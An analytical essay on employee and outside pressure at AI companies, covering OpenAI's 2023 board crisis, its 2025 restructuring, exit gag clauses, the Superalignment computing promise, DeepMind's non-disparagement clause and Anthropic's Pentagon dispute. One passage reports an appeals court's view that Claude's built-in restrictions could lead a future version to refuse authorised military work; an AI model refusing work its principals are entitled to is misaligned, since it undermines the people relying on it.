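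A threat to destroy a company also works only on people who want it to survive. OpenAI's stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In principle, that could happen without OpenAI. Sutskever testified that when the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, Toner replied that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

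Sutskever told the court in 2026 that he "didn't want [OpenAI] to be destroyed", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. On the Monday after the firing, he signed the letter against his own board and publicly regretted his part in removing Altman. Three of the four remaining directors still opposed Altman. They had enough votes to keep him out indefinitely, but did so for only one more day.

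### The executives behind the letter

Murati, whose name came first on the letter, had also helped to bring about the firing. Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and he testified that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He wanted the directors to dismiss Altman and had been considering it for at least a year, waiting until Altman's friends were not a majority of the board. Toner told the court that the two executives' concerns had materially advanced the board's own.

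Messages from the trial show that both Murati and Altman were close to the staff campaign. They exchanged 78 texts between Sunday evening and Monday morning. In one, Altman asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter, and Murati answered that it "wouldn't matter". The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), said the letter began circulating on Monday, so Altman was discussing when to send it within hours of its appearance, possibly before most employees had seen it. Early on Monday, Murati told Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that the board seemed close to resigning and that Sutskever had "signed our petition".

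None of this establishes who wrote the letter or whose idea it was. Hundreds of employees had spent the weekend posting hearts for Altman and the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and it would be unfair to treat them as merely serving someone else's plan. But the executives knew about the letter, signed it and treated its delivery as a tactic in their own negotiation. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* noted that several other company leaders also signed.

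The executives' support also makes the 97% harder to interpret. Engineers who signed the Google petition in 2018 were disagreeing with the head of their division. At OpenAI, the chief technology officer headed the list of signatories, and her side looked likely to win. Some of the 747 may have signed only because they did not want to be among the 23 people whose names were missing.

Toner believed that Murati could have won the staff over to the board's side. As interim chief executive, Murati declined to defend the firing in public or to tell her team that her own conversations with the board had contributed to it. Toner testified that Murati was waiting for the wind to settle and did not realise "that she was the wind". Toner had an obvious interest in sharing the blame, and by Sunday the anger may have been too great for one executive to calm. Still, her account fits Sutskever's testimony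 that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

### Whose victory it was

The board also faced pressure from people other than staff. That Monday, Fortune (2023) called Microsoft "clearly the power player here". Investors were still working to bring Altman back as employees signed the letter, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, and Thrive was withholding its money. The directors had been talking to Altman about returning before the letter existed.

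Microsoft and OpenAI's staff depended equally on each other for their power over the board. Microsoft could not vote the directors out, and its offer to hire everyone would have been useless if nobody had wanted to go. The threat by 747 employees to leave would have been much weaker without that offer.

At a rough guess, Altman had a 0.9 chance of returning as things stood. If the staff had reacted with indifference, as Sutskever expected, while the executives and investors pushed just as hard, the chance might have been 0.4. If the staff had revolted without Microsoft's offer, Thrive's money or a single sympathetic executive, it might have been 0.2. The staff's contribution is then 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and that of the executives and investors is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. These add up to more than 0.9 because each group needed the other, so the credit can't be divided into percentages. Different guesses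 would change the figures, but only strange ones would make either contribution small.

Directors may therefore find it very hard to remove a chief executive whom the staff like, which limits their ability to restrain an AI company. But in the letter, staff asked for a particular person to be in charge of what OpenAI built, sold and released, without asking for changes to any of it.

An earlier and much less famous episode is a better precedent for staff power at OpenAI. When the company was still a small nonprofit laboratory, according to Farrow and Marantz, its executives developed what insiders called the "countries plan", which would have played world powers, potentially including China and Russia, against one another in a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Page Hedley, a policy adviser, was aghast. Employees threatened to quit, and the executives abandoned the plan, although Altman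 went on to pursue variations of it. The staff prevailed without Microsoft's backing or a share sale at stake. But a few resignations could have crippled a laboratory that small, and the plan was easy to drop at that stage.

The employees who signed in 2023 gained no vote and no board seat. The new directors joined after close conversations with Altman, according to Farrow and Marantz, and the law firm that investigated him delivered its findings orally, with no written report. Altman then rejoined the board. By May 2024, Fortune (2024) described OpenAI as seemingly on the brink of civil war, as several prominent insiders left and accused it of abandoning its principles.

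### The plan to end nonprofit control

After the nonprofit board fired the head of a company worth tens of billions of dollars without consulting investors, they reportedly balked at leaving such a board in control. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* traces the 2024 restructuring plan to that worry, and OpenAI later conceded that nonprofit oversight had deterred investors. The company set out to remove the power that the board had used to fire Altman, whom the staff had since brought back.

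Since 2019, the nonprofit had controlled a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money from investors but capped their returns, with any profit above the cap going to the nonprofit. When Altman praised this arrangement to Congress in May 2023, he listed nonprofit control first among the features that kept OpenAI focused on its mission. Under the new plan, the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would give up control of it in exchange for shares. The nonprofit would spend the proceeds on charity in areas such as health care, education and science.

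OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025). Investors in earlier rounds had negotiated the right to take their money back, with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its structure.

Current employees also stood to gain. OpenAI told a court that its unusual structure made it harder to recruit and keep skilled people, who could get conventional shares from any competitor. As in November 2023, staff with stock had a financial reason to want what Altman wanted. Public opposition came mainly from former employees.

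### The former employees' letter

OpenAI faced three challenges in April 2025. On April 9, a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups petitioned the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Two days later, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge for permission to submit a brief in a lawsuit against the company by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now ran a competitor. The former employees accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them, Fortune (2025) reported. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, followed on April 23.

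The letter had more than 30 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, all Nobel laureates. News reports counted nine former OpenAI employees among them. Hedley, the policy adviser at the time of the countries plan, was a co-author and brings the total to ten. At least some of these former employees could not have spoken so freely a year earlier, before OpenAI gave up enforcing exit agreements that forbade criticism.

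The signatories argued that the nonprofit's mission, under its articles, was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and that building AGI was only one way of doing that. The nonprofit's directors owed a legal duty to the public, which the two attorneys general could enforce, whereas only shareholders could sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose. The signatories concluded that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling the Manhattan Project to a company in 1943 so that the charity could pursue other good causes.

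OpenAI's main defence was that it had to compete, because if it could not raise money and hire the best people, somebody else would build AGI first, and a nonprofit that controlled a failed laboratory could not protect anyone. The signatories replied that this argument assumed the world was better off with OpenAI in front, and that the strongest reason to believe so was the structure OpenAI wanted to abandon. They also noted that the company's charter promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.

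This part of the dispute is hard to resolve because each side may be right about the risk that concerns it. The signatories had a stronger case on a narrower point. Investors had complained mainly about the caps on their profits, and OpenAI had never explained why lifting a cap also required the nonprofit to give up control.

OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the nonprofit would be stronger under the plan, and that Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work", was also a public benefit corporation. The group replied that none of the former employees who had signed worked at Anthropic.

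These former employees had much less to threaten OpenAI with than the staff of 2023, because they had already left and the company no longer needed their work. But they could describe what OpenAI had promised its recruits, and they sensibly appealed to the two attorneys general, who both had to approve the plan.

### What OpenAI gave up

On May 5, 2025, twelve days after the letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it had made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general. Taylor was still the board's chair, though he had written in November 2023 that he intended to step away once the transition was over.

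In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Bonta dated May 15, the company's representatives accused the April 9 coalition of "serious misconceptions" and said the nonprofit would license the core technology without owning it. Hedley meanwhile discussed the new plan on a podcast, *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI's Latest Corporate Governance Pivot* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025). The Not for Private Gain group maintained that five of the six safeguards it cared about would still disappear.

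OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit kept control through its right to appoint the corporation's directors, and received a stake then worth $130 billion, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). The former employees had wanted the mission to come before profit in every decision, but they got this only for decisions about safety and security. They had also wanted to keep the caps on investors' returns, which were removed entirely. Their other requests were for the nonprofit to own AGI and for a board with enough independence and its own staff to resist management.

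The outcome matched the distinction the signatories had made between capital and control. Investors got ordinary shares with no cap on returns, and the nonprofit kept the power to choose directors. OpenAI's concession was therefore smaller than it first appears, since the company still got its funding.

The control the nonprofit kept may also be weaker than it sounds. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, his lawyer Steven Molo argued that the nonprofit was only nominally in charge and that its leaders had hired no employees until a month before the trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Molo was arguing for his client, but a controlling shareholder with no staff would struggle to check what the company told it.

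### Officials, lawsuits and former staff

The attorneys general probably did the most to change the plan. Altman, his board and his investors had all supported ending nonprofit control. But OpenAI needed the attorneys general's permission, faced a deadline, and could have lost billions of dollars if either state refused. If it hadn't needed permission, there was perhaps one chance in twenty that it would have changed course. SFist describes months of tense exchanges with California's attorney general before the final agreement.

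The influence of Musk's lawsuit is harder to judge. No court ordered OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* reported that in May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge dismissed his claims without deciding whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk said he would appeal. In the spring of 2025, however, nobody knew how the case would end, and Musk was asking for billions in damages. By keeping the nonprofit in control, OpenAI could at least tell a jury that the charity still ran the company.

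Musk also interfered outside the courtroom. In February 2025, a group led by his company xAI offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which made it awkward for OpenAI to argue that the nonprofit should give up control for much less. But a rival's attacks can backfire. In its letter to Bonta, OpenAI dwelt on Musk and treated the civil society groups' objections as if they served his interests, which would have been harder if he had stayed out of the dispute.

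The former employees probably made a smaller difference to the decision itself. Twelve days is very little time for a company to redesign its ownership, so OpenAI was almost certainly discussing the change with officials before the letter appeared. If the attorneys general had a 60% chance of insisting on nonprofit control without the former employees' help, the brief and the letter might have raised it to 70%. That increase would be well below the staff's contribution in November 2023, but the former employees were opposing the chief executive from outside the company, with no financial leverage.

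Even this estimate could be too low. The April 9 coalition had concentrated on getting the nonprofit a fair price for what it gave up, while the former employees and their co-signatories said that control was not for sale at any price. Of these two remedies, Bonta and Jennings chose the one closer to the former employees' letter, settling on terms that kept the nonprofit in control. They could have reached that position from charity law alone, and their lawyers had been studying the plan for months.

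## Non-disparagement clauses and computing power promised to safety staff

The former employees who opposed OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 could speak more freely partly because of a dispute a year earlier. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Journalists exposed the arrangement that month, and within about a week OpenAI was releasing former staff from the promise.

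Another dispute, over computing power, peaked at the same time. In 2023 OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and the company dissolved the team. Staff in both disputes faced the same executives in the same few weeks, so the results probably differed largely because of what the staff asked for.

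### How the exit agreement worked

A non-disparagement clause forbids someone from criticising a company, whereas a confidentiality agreement only forbids them from revealing its secrets. If a newspaper reports that a laboratory released a model before finishing the safety tests, a non-disparagement clause would stop a former employee from calling the decision reckless. A confidentiality agreement alone would allow the criticism, as long as the former employee added no inside information.

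People leaving OpenAI had to accept both kinds of restriction. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* excerpts reports by Kelsey Piper of Vox, who found that the ban on criticism lasted for life. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed breached it, so a former employee who had signed could not warn a friend who was considering a job at OpenAI.

OpenAI enforced these terms through equity. It paid staff partly in units, its equivalent of shares. To keep their vested units, departing employees had to sign a release of claims within 60 days, according to a separation letter that Vox obtained and Hasnain quoted in an online reading log. The release waived their right to sue and included the ban on criticism. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that some employees got only a week to decide, which is very little time to find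 a lawyer, and that most of those leaving signed.

An employee who resigns normally loses only unvested stock, but OpenAI's terms put vested stock at risk too. With a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years, someone leaving after one year could also lose $1 million in vested stock, and someone leaving after four could lose the full $4 million. The threat was therefore greatest for the longest-serving employees, who were likely to know the most. Business Insider quoted Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, calling a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

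OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but a threat can deter people without being carried out. If a former employee held $2 million in units and saw a 5% chance of losing them by publishing a critical essay, the expected cost of publishing would be $100,000, before any legal fees. The employee also could not avoid the risk by selling first, because OpenAI's units did not trade on a stock exchange.

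### A week in May

On Saturday, May 18, after Vox's first report, Altman wrote on X that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He said he had not known about the provision for cancelling equity, that he should have, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". The following Wednesday, Vox published documents that former employees had leaked, which made his account harder to believe. On Thursday, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was releasing most former employees from the ban on criticism. The company also told them that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed.

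Altman signed the incorporation papers, dated April 10, 2023, for the holding company that managed OpenAI's equity, which included provisions for taking units back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, then the vice-president in charge of personnel, signed the separation letter with the 60-day rule. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, reportedly signed the non-disclosure agreement.

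Altman may not have read every page of the incorporation papers, since chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers prepare. Kwon has less excuse, because the separation letter stated the condition in one plain sentence. He told employees that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the failure to catch it sooner was "on me".

That month is the best evidence of what the leak achieved. If Kwon's dates are right, people at OpenAI knew about the problem for several weeks without telling former staff that they were free to speak. The company then acted within days of Vox's report. Its lawyers may already have been drafting new terms, and it would probably have dropped the threat to equity eventually. Lifting the ban on criticism for people who had already left was a bigger step, which OpenAI had little reason to take unprompted. Without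 the leak, there was perhaps a 5% chance that it would have released former staff in general from the ban that month, and perhaps a 30% chance that it would have done so within two years.

The same executives who had approved the terms withdrew them, under pressure that began with former employees. At least some of those employees were presumably risking the penalty described in the documents they leaked.

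OpenAI seems to have kept its promise. Former employees criticised it in court and in an open letter in the spring of 2025. That June, two watchdog groups published "The OpenAI Files", a report on the company's governance and safety culture based partly on insiders' accounts (Nolan, 2025).

### The promised computing power

Safety research on large AI models uses the same scarce chips as product development. Researchers need to train models, alter them and run them many thousands of times. Without enough chips, they can propose a way to control a powerful model but cannot test whether it works. The Superalignment team needed a guaranteed share of computing power to run its own experiments without queuing behind the product teams.

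Jan Leike led the team with Sutskever. Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly* listed both among the recent departures, along with team members Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, and linked their exits to the team's dissolution. Leike said publicly that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who also resigned, shared Leike's concerns and said OpenAI needed to improve its accountability, transparency and policy enforcement.

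Promises to give safety staff a percentage of a company's computing power are hard to check. An AI company's stock of chips grows quickly, so the size of the promise depends on when the stock is counted. If a company owns 100,000 chips today and will own 400,000 in two years, a fifth of today's stock is 20,000 chips, which will be only 5% of the later total. The company can also deliver the computing power late, or count work that the safety team would call product testing. Checking whether the company kept its promise would require the allocation records, the total capacity and an agreed definition of safety research. People outside the company have none of these, and a researcher inside it may have only some.

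Even with perfect records, staff had no obvious way to make OpenAI provide the computing power it had promised. OpenAI owned the chips, and executives decided who used them. An employee can sue over unpaid wages because a contract specifies what the company owes that person, but one who sued over computing power would struggle to show a personal right to it or a loss that a court could measure in money.

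Complaining was also risky. Publishing the team's computing allocation would have revealed confidential information, and until late May, anyone who resigned and criticised the company could have lost their equity under the exit agreement. The agreement therefore made it safer for OpenAI to disappoint its safety researchers, whether or not anyone intended that.

The researchers' main remaining power was to resign. Leike's resignation drew attention to the problem, but the departures also removed the people best placed to keep asking for the promised computing power. Hirschman warned that an organisation can lose its strongest critics first, and his warning fits this case well.

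Sutskever was an executive himself, though, so the team's collapse was not simply a defeat of staff by executives. He had lost his board seat when Altman returned, which left the team with a weaker sponsor at the start of 2024 than it had when OpenAI made the promise. Nobody can say whether he would have secured more computing power had he kept his position, but a promise is fragile when it depends on one executive's standing.

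### Why OpenAI met only one of the demands

Releasing former staff from the ban on criticism cost OpenAI very little money. OpenAI said it had never acted on the threat to their equity, so it gave up only their silence. Reserving computing power for safety staff can cost much more. To use invented figures, if a company could rent out its 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, reserving 20,000 of them would cost about $350 million a year in lost rent. Executives would notice an expense of that kind, and they would also worry about falling behind a rival that used all its chips to build products.

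Staff also had a common interest in changing the exit terms. Every current employee would eventually leave and wanted to be sure of keeping what they had earned. Recruits wanted the same assurance, and a company that pays partly in equity has trouble hiring people who doubt that the equity is theirs. By contrast, other teams could not use the chips that went to the Superalignment team, so many colleagues had a reason to prefer that OpenAI break its promise to that team.

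The exit terms were also easier to check, because reporters could publish a separation letter and readers could see what it required. After the release, each former employee could keep a written statement from OpenAI to rely on if the company changed its mind. The safety team had no such protection, because executives had to honour the computing promise again whenever another team asked for more chips. That would have taken hundreds of decisions, whereas releasing former staff took only one.

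Legal risk probably mattered less than one might expect. The exit provision had existed since 2019, along with any legal weakness in it, but OpenAI changed course only when the public found out. The company did have more to fear from a lawsuit over vested shares, which are employees' property, than from one over promised computing power.

A safety team that wants a promise like this to last should therefore settle the details before its members accept their jobs, when they have the most bargaining power. It could ask the company to specify the total used to calculate the team's share, report the amount every quarter, and let someone outside the product organisation allocate it. Chips would still be expensive, but executives would find it harder to break the promise quietly.

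### The right to warn

On June 4, 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released its former staff, thirteen people published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over AI risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay;
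2. to give current and former staff an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation;
3. to support a culture of open criticism in which staff may raise concerns publicly, provided they protect trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focuses on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. A company can legally make a model that its own researchers consider dangerous.

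Some readers found the accusations accompanying the letter disappointing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who helped organise it, said the company was "recklessly racing" to build AGI. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, his only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, and OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record.

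Platformer suggested that the charges were thin because agreements with the company stopped employees from saying more. That is plausible, because lifting the ban on criticism did not free anyone to publish internal test results or emails. Outsiders therefore had little evidence for judging whether Kokotajlo was right. Granting the signatories' fourth request would have provided that evidence. That request is also the hardest for a company to accept, since an employee who is sincerely mistaken about a danger could reveal valuable secrets.

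OpenAI had largely met the first request before the letter appeared, but Google DeepMind had not. That same year, it was still asking a London researcher to sign a confidentiality agreement that banned criticism for life.

### The same clause at Google DeepMind

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power more efficiently through electrical grids. She resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she had stopped work once before. The day after Google announced its classified contract with the Pentagon in April, she began a personal "sick-out", using sick leave and holiday.

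Liguori told the BBC on October 21 that her contract in principle forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life, but she criticised it anyway. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had resigned earlier that month over the same kind of work, posted the clause's wording from an agreement he signed in 2024. He said it contained no exception for disclosures protected by whistleblowing law, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, credits Liguori with sharing the employment agreement, and both she and Kirsch may have done so. Her interview prompted colleagues to look at their own contracts, where some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, and some posted an emoji reading "1984".

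On October 30 a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. On November 3 a spokesperson said that Google had recently updated its terms for new hires so that the ban on criticism would end when they left. The spokesperson added that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

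These statements left existing contracts as they were. A company's assurance that it will not enforce a clause gives employees some protection, but less than deleting the clause would, especially if a later executive takes a different view. Employees asked Google to remove the clause from current contracts as well. Google did not say in its public statement in November whether it would, but by December 1 the company was looking to do so, according to Steinhorn.

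Kirsch said he had raised the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September and that nothing changed. Nine days after he and Liguori went public, Google promised not to enforce it. As at OpenAI, the company may already have been preparing a change, and it is unclear from "recently" whether Google rewrote its terms for new hires before or after October 21. The promise to former employees is easier to attribute to the two researchers, because the executive made it in reply to the internal discussion that followed Liguori's interview.

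DeepMind's researchers may also have been in a stronger position than most employees. Liguori looked into other frontier laboratories and found none with such a restrictive clause, so DeepMind risked looking worse than its competitors to the people it wanted to hire. Staff told Steinhorn that the company was very worried about losing researchers. Liguori had taken part in the union campaign at the London office, and employees thought the bad publicity had made managers more cautious in dealing with it.

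### What British law protects

Part of the DeepMind clause was probably unenforceable from the start. Under section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996, a term in a worker's agreement is void insofar as it would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. For a disclosure to be protected, the worker must reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of several specified failures, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health and safety.

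The law protects some critics better than others. A researcher who revealed that managers had hidden evidence of a safety defect would have a good claim to protection. One who said, as Liguori did, that Google's military work made them ashamed would have a weaker claim, because that is an opinion and a government may lawfully buy AI for its armed forces. The *Right to Warn* signatories had described the same difficulty two years earlier.

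Even an unenforceable clause can keep people quiet. Few researchers know which disclosures are legally protected, and finding out in court would be expensive. One DeepMind employee concluded that if the company couldn't enforce the clause, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". Google may equally have copied it from an old template without much thought, but that wouldn't have made a nervous employee any safer.

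New British rules due in January 2027 will do little to change this. They will void non-disparagement and other clauses that stop workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination, according to the law firm VWV's *NDA Restrictions In Harassment And Discrimination Cases Will Now Take Effect* (2026). But the rules don't cover warnings about dangerous technology, and they apply only to agreements made after they take effect. A DeepMind researcher who signed an agreement in 2024 will have to rely on the 1996 law or on Google's goodwill.

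### The demand that Google did not meet

Liguori resigned because she wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli militaries, not because of a contract clause, and Google did not concede this. A spokesperson told the BBC that the company reviewed its public-sector contracts through a consistent process and complied with its own AI principles, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Kirsch thought those controls were inadequate. He argued that current models were "not robust enough" for such uses, and he shared the April petitioners' worry about monitoring them on classified networks.

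Google therefore responded much as OpenAI had in 2024. It loosened a restriction on what staff could say, which was embarrassing to defend and easy to give up, and kept a decision that executives valued and controlled. Staff also had no way to enforce an assurance they had received about the military work. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the Pentagon deal, resigned in June 2026 and later wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign such a deal.

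Liguori helped organise a demonstration outside DeepMind's office in February, but eventually decided that petitions were not enough. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

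## Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms and the staff response, 2026

In the winter of 2025–26, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let the military use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to permit their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never applied to an American firm.

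At Google in 2018 and OpenAI in 2024, employees or former employees objected to their executives' decisions. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive objected to the Pentagon's terms. Employees of Google and OpenAI then asked their own executives to take the same position, but both companies signed agreements with the Pentagon.

### Three months of negotiation

Anthropic's military contracts had always excluded the two disputed uses. Rita Lin, the federal judge who heard one of the company's two lawsuits, described this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). While those restrictions were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

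The argument began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions, and it agreed to drop all but two. From early December to early March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth made a compromise harder on January 9 by ordering that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision.

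On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and told him that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei noted that these threats were contradictory, since they treated the company as a danger to national security but its product as essential.

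Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave different reasons for the two restrictions. He objected to surveillance partly on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble those scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because current models were too unreliable. He thought such weapons might eventually be critical to national defence, and had offered to help the Pentagon make them more dependable.

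Anthropic's position was much narrower than that of the Google employees who asked their company in April to refuse all classified work. Amodei was proud that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks.

The restrictions were also only contractual. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The Google petitioners thought that a limit nobody could monitor was close to worthless. Amodei evidently disagreed, and his view has some merit. A cautious official can cite a written prohibition, and the company has grounds to end the contract if a violation becomes public. But the prohibition would do little to stop officials determined to break it in secret.

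### What the refusal cost

Hegseth went further than cancelling contracts and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped military suppliers from buying Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other military-related clients, and billions of dollars of total revenue in 2026.

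Those were a plaintiff's forecasts, and the worst of them did not come true, because on March 26 Lin suspended the measures she was reviewing. They still give an idea of what Amodei was risking. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $70 billion, so the $200 million agreement was worth about a day's revenue and a $3 billion loss would be about 4% of a year's. Anthropic was growing fast, so the same loss would have been a considerably larger share of annual revenue in February.

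Refusing the contract would therefore have cost Anthropic little if the government had not punished it. Amodei knew about the threat of punishment when he published his refusal on February 26. He could not have known that a court would intervene within a month, or that some customers would boycott OpenAI for taking a deal. The refusal may have eventually helped Anthropic's reputation, but marketing seems an implausible motive for it.

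The Pentagon still used Anthropic's models to support its operations in the war with Iran after Anthropic refused its terms and the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In April, the White House was discussing how the government might use Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding security flaws in software.

### Two courts, two answers

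The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and on March 9 the company challenged the designations in separate courts. The case before Lin, in San Francisco, concerned a power Congress created in 2010 to protect sensitive military systems from sabotage by an adversary, as well as Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement. The other, in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

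Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand. The timing was strong evidence of retaliation, because nothing in the record showed anyone at the Pentagon raising a supply chain concern until the dispute became public, and Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei's statement. On March 4, a day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael was still sending Amodei contract language and telling him, "I think we are very close here."

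Less than a month later, the appeals court upheld the other designation, two to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but considered them irrelevant. It held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude would lead a future version to refuse work the military considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covered (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

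The majority's reasoning could affect other companies, because every frontier laboratory trains its models to decline some requests. If built-in restrictions can make a supplier a risk, officials could in principle use the same law against OpenAI after a future disagreement.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18. The court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive branch.

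Until the court acts, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors from using it in work for the department. The ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, and Lin's decision still protects its ordinary business with defence contractors.

Neither side had changed its position by November. The day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which go beyond the two exceptions Amodei described in February.

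### Did Anthropic's staff make Amodei refuse?

Lin's account of the negotiations mentions only executives on Anthropic's side. Amodei wrote the emails to Michael, and he and the head of policy, Sarah Heck, attended the meeting with Hegseth. Ordinary employees might still have influenced the decision in private, or Amodei might have anticipated what they would do if he gave in.

His earlier statements suggest that he needed little persuasion. The two restrictions had been in Anthropic's military contracts from the start. In January he published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and on February 12 he discussed the subject again in an interview with the *New York Times*. These public statements made it more embarrassing to back down, so it is less likely that he was bluffing or reluctantly following his employees.

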